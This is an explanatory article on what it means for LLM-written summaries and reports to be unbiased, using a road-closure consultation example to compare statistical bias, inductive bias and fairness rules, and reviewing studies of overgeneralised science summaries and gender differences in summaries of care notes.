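# What it means for a machine-written report or summary to be unbiased, and how far that can be achieved

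## How machine-written summaries are made and what people call biased in them

A machine-written summary is a text that a large language model (LLM) produces from other texts. An LLM is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use LLMs to condense news stories, search results and meeting notes, and to write longer reports that draw on many documents. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews, the company's version of these summaries, each month.

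Readers generally want machine-written reports and summaries to be unbiased, but they mean different things by it. One reader may object that a summary gets the numbers wrong, always in the same direction, and another that it demeans a group of people or takes sides in a political dispute. Judging any of these complaints requires some knowledge of how summaries are made and where people's choices shape them.

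### An example: the road closure consultation

Suppose a town council proposes to close a road and invites residents to comment. Of the 100 responses it receives, 60 support the closure, 30 oppose it and 10 want the road closed only part of the time. The council asks an LLM to summarise the responses for its members. A separate survey of the whole town finds 40% in favour of the closure, 50% against it and 10% in favour of a part-time closure.

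The case is imaginary, but the gap between the two sets of figures is of a familiar kind, because people decide for themselves whether to answer a consultation. If the survey is accurate, supporters were 2.5 times as likely to respond as opponents. (Supporters make up 60% of the responses and 40% of the town, a ratio of 1.5. For opponents the ratio is 30 to 50, or 0.6.)

### How an LLM produces a summary

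Most of the work of producing a summary happens long before the council has any responses to summarise. In the first stage, pretraining, developers assemble a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that did come next a slightly higher probability in future. Training therefore lowers the average value of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. After trillions of these predictions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including 100 consultation responses followed by the word "Summary".

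Developers choose which websites to collect, which languages to include, what to filter out and how often to repeat the material they consider good. If the collection contains far more writing in favour of road closures than against them, the model may be more likely to use the supporters' vocabulary than the opponents'. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says that developers make countless decisions about data and how a system should respond, and that each can introduce bias.

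After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow requests, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices so that it gives each answer a score *r*. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and an answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time. Further training makes the LLM more likely to produce answers with high scores. In Constitutional AI, a related method that the AI company Anthropic introduced, a model does much of the rating by comparing answers against a written list of principles.

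At this stage, developers choose the raters, the instructions they receive and the principles on the list. If raters tend to like summaries that sound balanced, the LLM may learn to write that residents "were divided", whether the responses split 60 to 30 or 90 to 5. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the data behind RLHF may be biased unintentionally, though people sometimes bias it on purpose to shape what the model writes. This stage has also become more important. Improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from refinements after the initial training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news article on the International AI Safety Report.

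Neither kind of training gives the model the council's 100 responses. Someone has to paste them into the request, or the system has to retrieve them. A common retrieval method cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the search query in the same way and passes the closest matches to the model. The system's builders decide which documents the search covers and how many passages the model receives. With a limit of 20 passages and one response in each, the model would receive only 20 of the 100 responses. If the query were "benefits of the road closure", all 20 might come from supporters.

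Current models can take in 100 short responses at once, so the problem is avoidable for a consultation of this size. It matters more for a report that draws on the open web, where no system reads everything. Many systems now search in several rounds, with each round's results affecting the next search, so a lopsided first query can influence the whole report. Companies also decide when to offer a summary. Google switches AI Overviews off for some news queries, particularly those about breaking or developing stories, and shows original reporting instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

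The model also receives instructions from the company that runs the product, in a standing text called a system prompt, which users often do not see. Fisher and colleagues give the example of system prompts that tell a model to avoid subjective political questions. Other instructions come from the user, and small differences in their wording can change the summary. A council officer who asks for "the main concerns that residents raised", perhaps meaning only "summarise the responses", will probably get a summary in which the 30 opponents take up most of the space, because supporters of a plan have fewer concerns about it.

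Finally, the model writes the summary one token at a time, usually with some randomness. Suppose the summary so far reads "Residents were", and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "broadly" (as in "broadly supportive"), 0.3 to "divided" and 0.2 to "mostly". The software draws one of these words at random according to their probabilities. Developers can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, "divided" appears in 30% of runs, and at 0.5 it appears in about 24%. Close to zero it almost never appears, because the software almost always picks the most likely word. The model then predicts the rest of the text based partly on the word drawn. A summary that begins "Residents were divided" is likely to go on to describe a disagreement,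 while one that begins "Residents were broadly supportive" is likely to go on to describe the reasons for support. The council could therefore give the same model the same request twice and get summaries with different emphases.

### Four things that people call biased

A person who calls a summary biased may mean the source material, the system that produced the summary, the summary itself or its effect on readers. Any one of these can be biased while another is not.

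In the consultation, for example, supporters responded at a much higher rate than opponents, so the responses do not represent the town. An LLM can report the 60, 30 and 10 responses without error, and the summary will still be a poor guide to opinion in the town. Editing the summary would not fix this, because the problem is who chose to write to the council.

Bias in a system is a pattern across many requests and runs, so a system can be unbiased even when a single text it writes is not. If the council ran its request ten times, and five summaries put support at 70 responses and five put it at 50, the average would be 60, which is correct. The system would not lean either way on this request, but every summary would be wrong. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about politics, noting that a model that is neutral on average can still produce a biased answer because LLMs write with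 an element of chance. A system can also be biased when its individual answers take no side. A model that declines to discuss a political question takes no side in that answer, but if it declines only when the question comes from one side, the system is biased. Fisher and colleagues also consider the "ecosystem" of all the AI models in use, which may offer a wide range of viewpoints even where each model has its own lean.

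The effect on readers is a separate matter, because it depends on the reader as well as the text. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone asking what share of a budget should go to schools. If a model avoids the question by replying that the current share is 30%, it has only stated a fact, but the reader may take the reply as an endorsement of that figure. Stanford HAI cites research in which AI-written messages influenced people's attitudes to gun control and climate action, and in which AI affected how they allocated a budget. Those experiments concern political persuasion and biased models, so they do not show how much an ordinary summary influences its readers. Many readers probably see little beyond the summary, though. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers six countries, only a third of people said they consistently click through from AI search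 answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

### Earlier classifications of bias in computer systems

Computer scientists and philosophers were defining "bias" well before LLMs existed. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an influential classification in 1996, and *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, restates it. They define a computer system as biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Discrimination must be both systematic and unfair to count, so a systematic error is not bias unless it leads to an unfair outcome.

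Friedman and Nissenbaum divided such bias into three kinds by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes, and an LLM could absorb it from its training text. Technical bias comes from the design. The workshop report describes punch-card voting systems so confusing that less educated voters were more likely to spoil their ballots by accident. A retrieval limit that drops 80 of 100 responses could do similar harm. Emergent bias appears only in use, such as when a council adopts a summariser that works well in English but a third of its residents write in another language.

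The philosophers David Danks and Alex John London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" more broadly to mean any departure from a standard, whether or not the departure is bad. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and a system can meet one standard while failing another. In their example, women held 7.8% of the jobs in aerospace engineering, which is a clear statistical bias relative to the population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on the proper moral baseline and on how the disparity arose.

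The same summariser can be biased under one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose a system overstates the majority view by five percentage points in every consultation, whatever the subject, and nobody is worse off as a result. Danks and London would call it statistically biased, but Friedman and Nissenbaum would not call it biased at all, because no one has suffered an unfair outcome. People who disagree about whether a summary is biased may therefore agree on every fact about it and only be using different definitions.

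Danks and London also list five sources of bias. They do not present the list as complete, and the sources are sometimes hard to tell apart. The table applies each one to the road closure.

| Source of bias | How it could arise in the consultation summary |
|---|---|
| Training data | The model's training text contains many more arguments for road closures than against them. |
| Focus | The model gives more weight to responses from people with impressive job titles, although the council wants every resident to count equally. |
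| Processing | The software merges near-identical responses, so that 20 copies of a campaign letter count as one. |
| Transfer context | Developers tuned the system on news articles, and it puts the most dramatic response first. |
| Interpretation | Councillors take the share of responses in favour to be the share of the town in favour. |

The processing example may be a fault or a sensible precaution, depending on whether the council wants to count people or arguments. Danks and London stress that designers often introduce one bias deliberately to offset another. An analyst could, for example, weight each supporting response by two-thirds and each opposing response by one and two-thirds. The weighted totals would be 40, 50 and 10, as in the survey, so they would describe the town correctly but not the responses. Danks and London therefore regard calling an algorithm biased as uninformative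 unless the accuser names the standard and explains why departing from it is objectionable.

### What would an unbiased summary of the responses contain?

A summary of the consultation could simply report that 60 responses favoured closing the road, 30 opposed it and 10 wanted a part-time closure. A councillor who reads only this may well conclude that most of the town wants the road closed, when the survey puts support at 40%. Adding the survey result would prevent that mistake. But the council asked for a summary of the responses, and supporters who wrote in might reasonably ask why no other consultation summary includes such a correction.

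The count also doesn't settle how much space each view should get. In a 300-word summary, dividing the space in proportion to the responses would give supporters 180 words, opponents 90 and advocates of a part-time closure 30. Dividing it equally would give each group 100. Thirty words may be too few to explain how a part-time closure would work, and the council might end up adopting that option as a compromise. Some opponents may also depend on the road far more than anyone else in town, which neither method takes into account.

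There are three different demands on the council's summary. Freedom from systematic error means that the results of the procedure, averaged over many runs, should match a stated target, such as the views in the responses or the views in the town. Fairness means that the summary should treat and portray people and groups as it ought to. Neutrality means that the summary should not favour one side of the dispute, whether in how the council produces it, in its aim or in its effect. A council that asks for "an unbiased summary" has not yet chosen among these demands, and it is an open question whether one text could satisfy them all.

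## Statistical bias: systematic error against a stated target

Of the three demands on the council's summary, freedom from systematic error is the only one with an exact definition. It comes from statistics, where the word "bias" carries no suggestion of prejudice. An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate of some quantity, such as a rule for working out a town's average income from a sample of households. Its bias is its expected value minus the true value:

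bias = E[θ̂] − θ

In this formula, θ (theta) is the true value and θ̂ ("theta hat") is the estimate. E[θ̂], the expected value, is the average of all the estimates the rule could give, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose 60% of the responses support the road closure, and an LLM reports 60% in four runs out of five and 70% in the fifth. The expected value is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70, or 62%, so the bias is +2 percentage points.

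Statisticians call an estimator unbiased only if its bias is zero whatever the true value is. A system that reported 60% support in every consultation would be exactly right about this one, but 25 points too high about the next if only 35% of responses there were in favour.

Treating a summary as an estimate of how views are distributed requires getting numbers out of it. This is easy if the summary gives percentages, but if it says that "most residents" were in favour, the reader has to guess what share "most" means. Another approach is to count the sentences about each view. The two approaches can give different results, because a summary may report every percentage correctly and still spend most of its length on one side's arguments.

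### One summary and two targets

A summary that always reports 60% support, 30% opposition and 10% for a part-time closure has zero bias if the target θ is the split among the responses. If θ is the split in the town as a whole, as estimated by the survey, the same summary puts support 20 points too high and opposition 20 points too low, though its figure for a part-time closure is still correct. The formula for bias is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of θ.

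Collecting more responses would not close the gap. If 1,000 people wrote in and supporters were still 2.5 times as likely to write as opponents, the expected share in favour would still be about 60%. A survey of just 100 randomly chosen residents would give an unbiased estimate of the town's opinion, provided that everyone chosen replied. Its result would typically vary by about five points either way (the standard deviation is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, which is 0.049). The small random survey is therefore a much better way to learn what the town thinks than the large consultation. Reports that draw on the web are also affected by unrepresentative sources, and nobody has a survey to compare those sources with.

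The choice of target depends on what the council needs the summary for, not on statistics. If councillors have a duty to consider what residents wrote, the responses are the natural target. If they want to know how a referendum would go, the target is the people in the town who would vote.

### Five sentences for three views

Suppose the council chooses the responses as its target and wants a five-sentence summary that gives each view the same share of sentences as it has of the responses. (Whether views deserve proportional or equal space is a question of fairness.) Supporters would get 3 sentences, opponents 1.5 and advocates of a part-time closure 0.5. No summary can match these shares if each sentence covers only one view.

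A system can still be unbiased if it writes 3, 2 and 0 sentences half the time, and 3, 1 and 1 the other half. Over many runs, opponents get an average of 1.5 sentences and the part-time option gets 0.5, which are their correct shares. But every summary gets two of the three shares wrong. Half of them give opponents too much space and omit the part-time option, while the other half give opponents too little and the part-time option twice its share. The council will probably run the request only once, so the correct average does little for the ten people who suggested a part-time closure if that one summary leaves them out.

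Length is part of the difficulty. Ten sentences would divide exactly into 6, 3 and 1, but people who ask for a summary want something short, and the shorter the text, the more a small minority's share depends on rounding.

### Bias, variance and the smallest view

Bias measures only the average error, so statisticians often also use the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. It equals the bias squared plus the variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much they differ from run to run.

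For the part-time option, the true share is 0.1. The system described above gives it either no sentences or one in five, so the estimate is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average estimate is 0.1, so the bias is zero. Each estimate is 0.1 away from that average, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01, and the mean squared error is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01.

A system that always writes 3, 2 and 0 gives an estimate of 0 for the part-time option every time. The variance is zero, the bias is −0.1, and the mean squared error is (−0.1)² + 0 = 0.01, the same as before. Any system that gives this view either one sentence or none has a mean squared error of 0.01, however often it includes the view, because 0 and 0.2 are equally far from the target of 0.1.

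The two systems would nevertheless have very different effects over time, and bias reveals this difference while mean squared error does not. If the council held 20 consultations like this one, random inclusion would mention the smallest view in about ten of the summaries, while permanent omission would leave out the same people's view every time. A councillor who read a single summary without the part-time option could not tell which system had produced it.

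In other cases, though, a little bias is worth accepting because it reduces the overall error. The system imagined earlier, whose summaries put support at either 50% or 70%, is unbiased but has a mean squared error of 0.01. A system that always reported 62% would be biased by two points but have a mean squared error of only 0.0004. Almost any councillor would prefer it. But even a small bias can add up if the same system summarises thousands of consultations and always errs towards the majority, because its errors do not cancel out as random ones would.

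### Inductive bias

Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" in a technical sense, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples a learner has seen (quoted in Gordon and Desjardins's survey of the subject). This inductive bias has little to do with prejudice or average error, and a learner cannot generalise without it.

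A small example shows why. Suppose the council wants a program to sort responses into "for" and "against", and the program checks only whether a response contains the words "safer", "traffic" and "detour". Each word can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A sorting rule assigns "for" or "against" to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Staff then label some responses by hand, covering six of the eight combinations. Only four rules agree with all the labels. For each of the two unlabelled combinations, two of these rules give "for" and two give "against". Unless the program is built to favour some of these four rules over others, it can only guess at random how to sort responses with those two combinations.

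The program can sort the remaining combinations if it is given a preference for rules that depend on as few words as possible. If every labelled response containing "safer" is in favour and every other one is against, the program will pick the rule that looks only at "safer". It may sort the remaining combinations wrongly, but it has a basis for an answer. The same problem arises for an LLM on a much larger scale, because almost every request contains a sequence of words that never appeared in its training text. The model's design and training determine how it continues from that sequence.

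Some "bias" in Mitchell's sense is therefore necessary, but that does not justify a slanted report. An inductive bias settles what the evidence leaves open, and the council's responses already establish the level of support, with 60 people out of 100 in favour. A summary that puts the figure at 75% contradicts its source, and nothing in the theory of learning requires that. The need for some preference also does not justify any particular one. Gordon and Desjardins describe selecting and evaluating biases as a critical task for intelligent systems, which makes sense only if some biases are better than others.

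But the two kinds of bias can be connected. A preference a model acquired in training may lead to errors in one direction if it overrides the source text. For example, if most findings in the training text were stated confidently, the model may restate a tentative finding as a confident one.

### Summaries that claim more than the papers

Errors of this kind are easiest to study when the target is written down. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the scientific texts they summarized. The texts were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full-length medical articles.

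The researchers sorted the conclusions of every text into two classes. A conclusion was "generalised" if it had at least one of these features:

- a generic, meaning a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- the present tense for a result, where the past tense would have limited it to the people studied;
- a recommendation to do something.

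All other conclusions were "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know each text's source, reclassified 100 of them and largely agreed with the original coding (kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.95).

In one case, the original paper concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes on specified treatments. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

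Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. The models differed widely, as the results for four of them on the 100 medical abstracts show. "Broadened" means that only the summary had a generalised conclusion, and "narrowed" means that only the abstract did.

| Model | Broadened, simple request | Narrowed, simple request | Net, simple request | Net, request for accuracy |
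|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | +11 | +4 |

The net figures estimate bias as defined above. If each text scores 1 when its conclusion is generalised and 0 when it is restricted, each summary has an error of +1, 0 or −1. For LLaMA 3.3, the average error over the 100 abstracts is +0.69. An average error near zero does not mean that each summary is accurate. On the full set of 200 abstracts, an older model, Claude 2, had a net error close to zero but changed the scope of 23 conclusions, broadening 10 and narrowing 13.

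Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether people also drop qualifications when they condense a paper, using *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalised conclusions. For LLM summaries of the same articles, the odds were 4.85 times those for the human ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if 20% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, about 55% of the LLM summaries would, not 97%. Experts writing for experts are a demanding comparison, though, and university press offices might have generalised more often.

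Surprisingly, telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion to 1.90 times those for a simple request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's net error rose from 26 to 67 per 100 summaries, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who keep thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test this explanation. They also tried only one wording of the accuracy request, so the result does not show that every such instruction increases generalisation.

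How serious these errors are depends again on the target. This study counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would see nothing wrong with it. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree, saying that generalisations can be warranted and useful, and that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now. They took the source text as their standard and did not assess whether the evidence justified its claims. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already contained a generalised conclusion. If some of those conclusions went beyond the evidence, a summary could be faithful to the paper and still be biased relative to the evidence.

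### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later studies tested newer models but used different tasks and measures, so they do not show whether the figures above have risen or fallen. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) explored a possible cause by asking 432 people and two LLMs to rate scientific claims on five-point scales. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generic claims as less broad than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as broader and more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time, while 6% of the people chose it.

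If a model's training has linked generic wording with credibility, that could help explain why generics are so common in its summaries. But DeepSeek most often preferred the cautious "this study suggests", as most people did, even though an earlier DeepSeek model had broadened many conclusions in the 2025 study. A model's ratings of sentences may therefore be a poor predictor of how it writes.

Longer reports that draw on many documents show the same tendency to overstate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for conclusions stronger or broader than the evidence in the documents a report cites. The researchers' software extracts each main conclusion, searches the cited documents for evidence for and against it, and has an LLM score the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They consider a score of 3 or more materially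 misleading. Across four sets of research questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions reached that level for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

These shares may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. The scale also measures only overstatement, not conclusions weaker than the evidence, so it cannot provide a net figure like those for the abstracts. One possible reason for the errors is that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts in search results, which may omit a study's limitations. In a further experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for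 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone had much less effect.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions when models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another LLM judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgements were closer to the consensus of human annotators than the average annotator's were, though the annotators often disagreed. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 was an exception when it rewrote scientific findings as news. It changed the certainty of 46% of the findings but raised it in only 15%, so its errors leaned towards caution.

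Belem and colleagues also found that setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely word each time, made the distortion worse. Peters and Chin-Yee had found the opposite, with the odds of a generalised conclusion 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. The studies used different models, and one tested sentence rewriting while the other tested summaries of abstracts, so a low temperature cannot be relied on to reduce distortion.

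Instructions had a clearer effect. Telling the models to preserve the meaning and add no unsupported content reduced the number of changes, but the remaining changes still tended to increase certainty. Adding an instruction to preserve the original level of certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance, which removed most of the bias by the statistical definition. But about 40% of the rewritten sentences were still more or less certain than the originals, and someone who reads only one rewritten sentence can't tell whether its certainty has changed.

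## Fairness: how people and groups ought to be treated in a summary

A summary can match its statistical target and still treat someone badly. Counting can show that a system describes men and women differently, or that it gives opponents of a road closure a third of the space. Whether it should do so depends on what people deserve from a summary, which cannot be determined from the data. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on risk scores for criminal defendants, Chouldechova (2017) calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

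Suppose two of the 30 opponents in the consultation use wheelchairs, and the closure would leave them with no way to reach their doctor. Their proportional share of a ten-sentence summary is a fifth of a sentence, so the LLM leaves them out. The summary still gives the correct numbers for and against, and the correct amount of space to each side, but many people would call it unfair because it omits the two residents with the most to lose.

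A summary can also be fair by some standard and still be statistically biased. If the council decides that all three options deserve an equal hearing, it will want each to get a third of the space. Supporters then get 27 percentage points less space than their share of the responses, and advocates of a part-time closure get 23 points more. This is a statistical bias even though the council chose it deliberately.

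People also disagree about who or what a summary should be fair to. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked six annotators to judge summaries of tweets about the 2016 US election and the MeToo movement. The researchers varied the mix of political sides in the election summaries and the mix of male and female authors in the MeToo summaries. Depending on the topic, the annotators' judgements matched either the balance between groups of people or the coverage of different opinions. Six people aged 18 to 30 don't represent readers in general, but the distinction matters for the council too, because its summary could quote men and women equally often and still omit the part-time option.

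### Equal and proportional representation

Research on fair summaries often uses one of two rules. Proportional representation gives each view the share of the summary that it has in the sources, while equal representation gives every view the same share. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) defined both rules for collections of tweets. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to LLM-written summaries, and *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) uses them to score news summaries.

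Let *m* be the number of views, *p*_i the share of view *i* in the sources and *q*_i its share in the summary. The proportional rule requires *q*_i = *p*_i for every view, and the equal rule requires *q*_i = 1/*m*. A summary can therefore follow both rules if and only if *p*_i = 1/*m* for every view, which means that every view has the same share of the sources.

The consultation responses are unevenly split, so no summary of them can follow both rules. The table shows what each rule requires of a ten-sentence summary.

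| View | Responses | Sentences under the proportional rule | Sentences under the equal rule | Sentences per ten people under the equal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the closure | 60 | 6 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Against it | 30 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Part-time closure | 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The proportional rule gives one sentence to every ten people. Under the equal rule, ten people who want a part-time closure get six times as much space as ten supporters of the full closure.

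The council could also choose something in between, since Zhang and colleagues let users set any target distribution. It might guarantee each view two sentences and divide the other four in proportion to the responses, which would give the three views 4.4, 3.2 and 2.4 sentences.

### The case for each rule

The best argument for proportional representation is that every participant should count the same. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) turns this idea into a precise requirement by dividing the length of a summary equally among the participants. If 100 participants share 300 words, each controls three words, and ten who agree are together entitled to a 30-word statement. Each participant is matched to one statement, and longer statements represent more people.

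The summary fails the requirement if a group large enough to be entitled to a statement could choose one that every member would rate at or above a certain level, while every member rates the statement that now represents them below that level. For example, the ten people who want a part-time closure would have a valid complaint if the summary matched them to a statement in favour of closing the road completely.

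Boehmer and colleagues also imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A summary with one statement of equal length for each side would mention everyone's opinion. But they point out that readers could see it as "highly misleading", because equal space suggests equal support.

The best argument for equal representation is based on what the reader needs. A councillor has to understand an option before judging it, and a part-time closure takes as long to explain whether ten people suggested it or sixty. The number of responses is also a poor guide to an option's merit and, in this case, to opinion in the town. Dash and colleagues appeal to the principle that groups that are equal in a relevant respect deserve equal treatment. In their data, tweets from different groups were of similar quality, so each group had an equal claim to a place in the summary.

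Giving each view equal space need not mislead readers about the level of support, provided that the summary begins with the numbers. Deciding what counts as one view is harder. If the LLM divides the 30 opponents into 15 shopkeepers and 15 drivers, there are four views instead of three, and the opponents' share of the space rises from a third to half. Under the proportional rule, dividing the opponents makes no difference, because the two groups still get three sentences in total. But that rule favours whoever organises the most responses. A campaign can gain space by sending in 50 more copies of the same letter, even though they add no new argument.

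Dash and colleagues say that different applications may need different rules, and do not recommend one over the other. The proportional rule suits a summary meant to tell councillors what residents said, while the equal rule makes more sense for a briefing that explains the options before a vote.

### How summaries treat smaller groups

Automatic summaries often follow neither rule. Dash and colleagues tested eight older programs, which select existing tweets instead of writing new text, on 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US election. Of the tweets, 62% favoured the Republican side, 31% favoured the Democratic side and 7% were neutral, almost the same split as in the consultation. Each program chose 50 tweets, of which 3.6 would have been neutral under the proportional rule and 16.7 under the equal rule. One program chose six neutral tweets, and the other seven chose between none and three.

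Zhang and colleagues tested LLMs and counted a summary as unfair if any group's share fell below 80% of its share in the source. By this measure, 74% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon product reviews were unfair. The test is strict, because a summary failed if it under-represented even one of up to five star ratings. Human-written summaries often failed it too.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closer to the council's task. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life from people in the US, and asked the participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. LLMs then summarised the opinions, and the researchers scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Every model represented people who said their opinion differed less well than other participants, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and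 about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers compared randomly chosen groups instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002.

A model trained on human ratings produced these scores, and they correlated only moderately with people's own judgements, at about 0.48. A lower score for minorities is not necessarily unfair, because a summary that followed the proportional rule exactly would give rare opinions less space and might represent them less fully.

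### The counterfactual test

Rules for dividing space are little help when a summary is about one person, such as a patient. Researchers then often ask whether the summary would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. They copy the source, change only the person's gender or race, and compare the summaries of the two versions. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, uses a formal definition of this idea, known as counterfactual fairness. A system is fair to a person if, for every possible output *y*,

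P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a, X = x)

Here *A* is the protected attribute, such as gender. The person's actual gender is *a*, and *a*′ is another one. *X* is everything else about the person, with the value *x*, and Ŷ is the system's output. The arrow means the researcher sets the attribute to the value shown. For summaries, the equation requires every possible text to be equally likely for Mrs Smith and for an otherwise identical Mr Smith.

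Two summaries of the same note can differ by chance, so a difference between one pair is weak evidence of bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, argue that auditors should first measure how often the output changes when the request stays the same. They cite a clinical system that chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. If changing the patient's gender altered 9% of that system's choices, that would be almost no evidence that gender affected them.

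A model may also react to a particular name rather than to the group it suggests, so Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of LLMs in emergency departments, separates the two effects. In one version, Keisha becomes a man but keeps her name. In another, she is renamed Aaliyah, which suggests the same gender and race.

Passing the test does not make a summary good. A system that leaves out everyone's dementia treats men and women identically.

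### Long-term care notes

Rickman applied the test to social workers' notes on the needs of older people in London, written between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, rewrote each note with the gender swapped. Software then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of non-gendered words in each sentence. This left 617 pairs, in which the original note was about a woman in 361 cases and a man in 256.

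Four models summarised both versions of every note at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models were from 2019 and served as a comparison. The others were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024. Rickman then counted terms on several themes in the summaries. The two versions of each note used these terms equally often, so any difference in the counts arose during summarising.

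| Terms in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men, and both differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma also used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men, and "complex", often to describe a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, it wrote that Mr Smith had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but mentioned only "subsequent health complications" for Mrs Smith.

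That description of Mrs Smith is a real example of a summary that is accurate but arguably unfair. Rickman also looked for invented diagnoses by searching the output of all four models for 54 medical terms, and found only 18 cases where the term was not in the original note. Gemma's gender gap therefore came mainly from leaving out women's health problems, rather than inventing problems for men.

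Which group a difference in tone disadvantages depends on what the text is for. Two tone-rating programs scored Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women. Rickman interprets this apparent bias against men as a disadvantage for women, because care services go to people according to need, and someone whose illnesses seem milder may receive less help. In a job reference, the same difference in tone would probably favour women.

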